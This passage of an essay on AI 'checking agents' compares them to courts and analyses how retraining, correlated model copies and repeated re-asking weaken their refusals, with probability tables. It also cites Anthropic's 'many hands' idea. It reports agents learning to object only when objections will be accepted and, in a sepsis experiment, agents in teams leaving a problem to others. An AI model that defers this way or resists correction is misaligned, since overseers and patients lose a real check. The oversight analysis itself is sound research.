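A recorded objection can affect the people who run the agents because they have something to lose. If an agent warned that a program was missing sick patients and the hospital used it anyway, the hospital's managers could hardly claim afterward that they had not known. An objection can also help someone who already wants to stop justify doing so, as court orders did for some Southern school boards. A cautious manager could tell impatient colleagues that the safety check had failed. Both effects depend on people outside the team being able to see the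 record.

### How quickly someone can replace the checker

Presidents usually have to wait years to replace enough justices to change the Supreme Court's rulings, but the company that runs a checking agent can rewrite its instructions in minutes, and the change reaches every copy at once. The agent therefore could not delay a determined company the way the Court delayed a ban on child labor.

Retraining can also weaken a checking agent unintentionally. If a company rewards the agent whenever others accept its objections, the agent may learn to raise only those they will accept. Its acceptance rate would then be high but would be little evidence of its influence, just as a government's obedience to a deferential court is little evidence of the court's influence.

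Researchers can test a checking agent for deference in a way that nobody can test a court. They can plant a known violation in a team's work and count how often the agent objects. They can repeat the same case hundreds of times, telling the agent in half of the runs that the team will ignore its objections. If the agent objects less often in those runs, it is deferring.

Life tenure would be a bad solution for AI agents, because a checking agent may be mistaken or badly trained, and someone must be able to correct it. An agent that could resist correction would be like the judges Brutus feared, but much more dangerous. It would be more sensible to keep control of the checking agent away from the team it checks, for example by having another department or an outside evaluator approve changes to it. The company's leaders could still overrule everyone, but they would have to do it openly.

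### Refusing to be one of the "many hands"

An agent without enforcement power can still refuse to do its own part of the work. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to the constitution, people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and ordinary employees. If AI can do those people's jobs, their refusal is no longer a check on such seizures. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs, and to refuse to help with an illegitimate one, even if Anthropic asks.

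People have similar protection against a forbidden arrest because it also needs more than one official, and some may refuse. A checking agent that objects could make such refusals more likely by telling the other agents that something is wrong, much as a court ruling can help citizens resist together.

Suppose an action needs five agents, and each refuses after an objection with probability 0.3. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is

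1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

If all five decide alike, the chance is only 30%. Copies of one model, with the same training and instructions, may well decide alike. Anthropic's constitution warns that the choices made by copies of a model are highly correlated. Using different models would help if their judgments really differ.

| How the five agents decide | Chance that at least one refuses |
|---|---|
| All alike | 30% |
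| In two groups, each deciding alike | 51% |
| In three groups, each deciding alike | 66% |
| All independently | 83% |

Adding more copies of the same model would not help, because twenty agents that all decided alike would still refuse only 30% of the time. If they decided independently, at least one would almost certainly refuse.

These figures assume that one refusal stops the action. But someone who controls the agents can replace the one that refused, or ask again in different words. Suppose that person can make several attempts at each of the five jobs.

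| Attempts at each job | Independent decisions | Identical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 30% |
| 2 | 38% | 30% |
| 3 | 13% | 30% |

With three attempts, the independent agents stop the action less often than the identical ones. If each attempt is a new draw, someone who keeps asking will eventually find five agents willing to help, whereas asking again changes nothing if every copy has the same fixed response. Variety among agents therefore protects against a shared mistake but makes it easier to succeed by asking repeatedly. An operator who wanted both protections could use different models and treat any refusal as final until a person had reviewed it.

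Each agent's chance of refusing is also unlikely to stay at 30% as the team grows. In the sepsis experiment, agents that would have fixed a problem when working alone often left it to others when in a team. If being one of five lowers each agent's chance of refusing to below about 7%, the team is less likely to produce a refusal than one agent working alone, even if the five decide independently.

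Refusals can also block harmless actions, because objections are sometimes wrong. If five agents each independently have a 5% chance of refusing after a mistaken objection, and one refusal is enough to block an action, they will block 23% of the harmless actions that draw such an objection. A company that loses that many will be tempted to train its agents to refuse less often.

A company can quickly retrain a model that objects and replace every copy, while a general who wants soldiers to fire on a crowd cannot change the minds of the whole army overnight. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse even Anthropic, yet Anthropic also decides how to train the next Claude. For now, retraining still takes engineers, who could refuse to do it.
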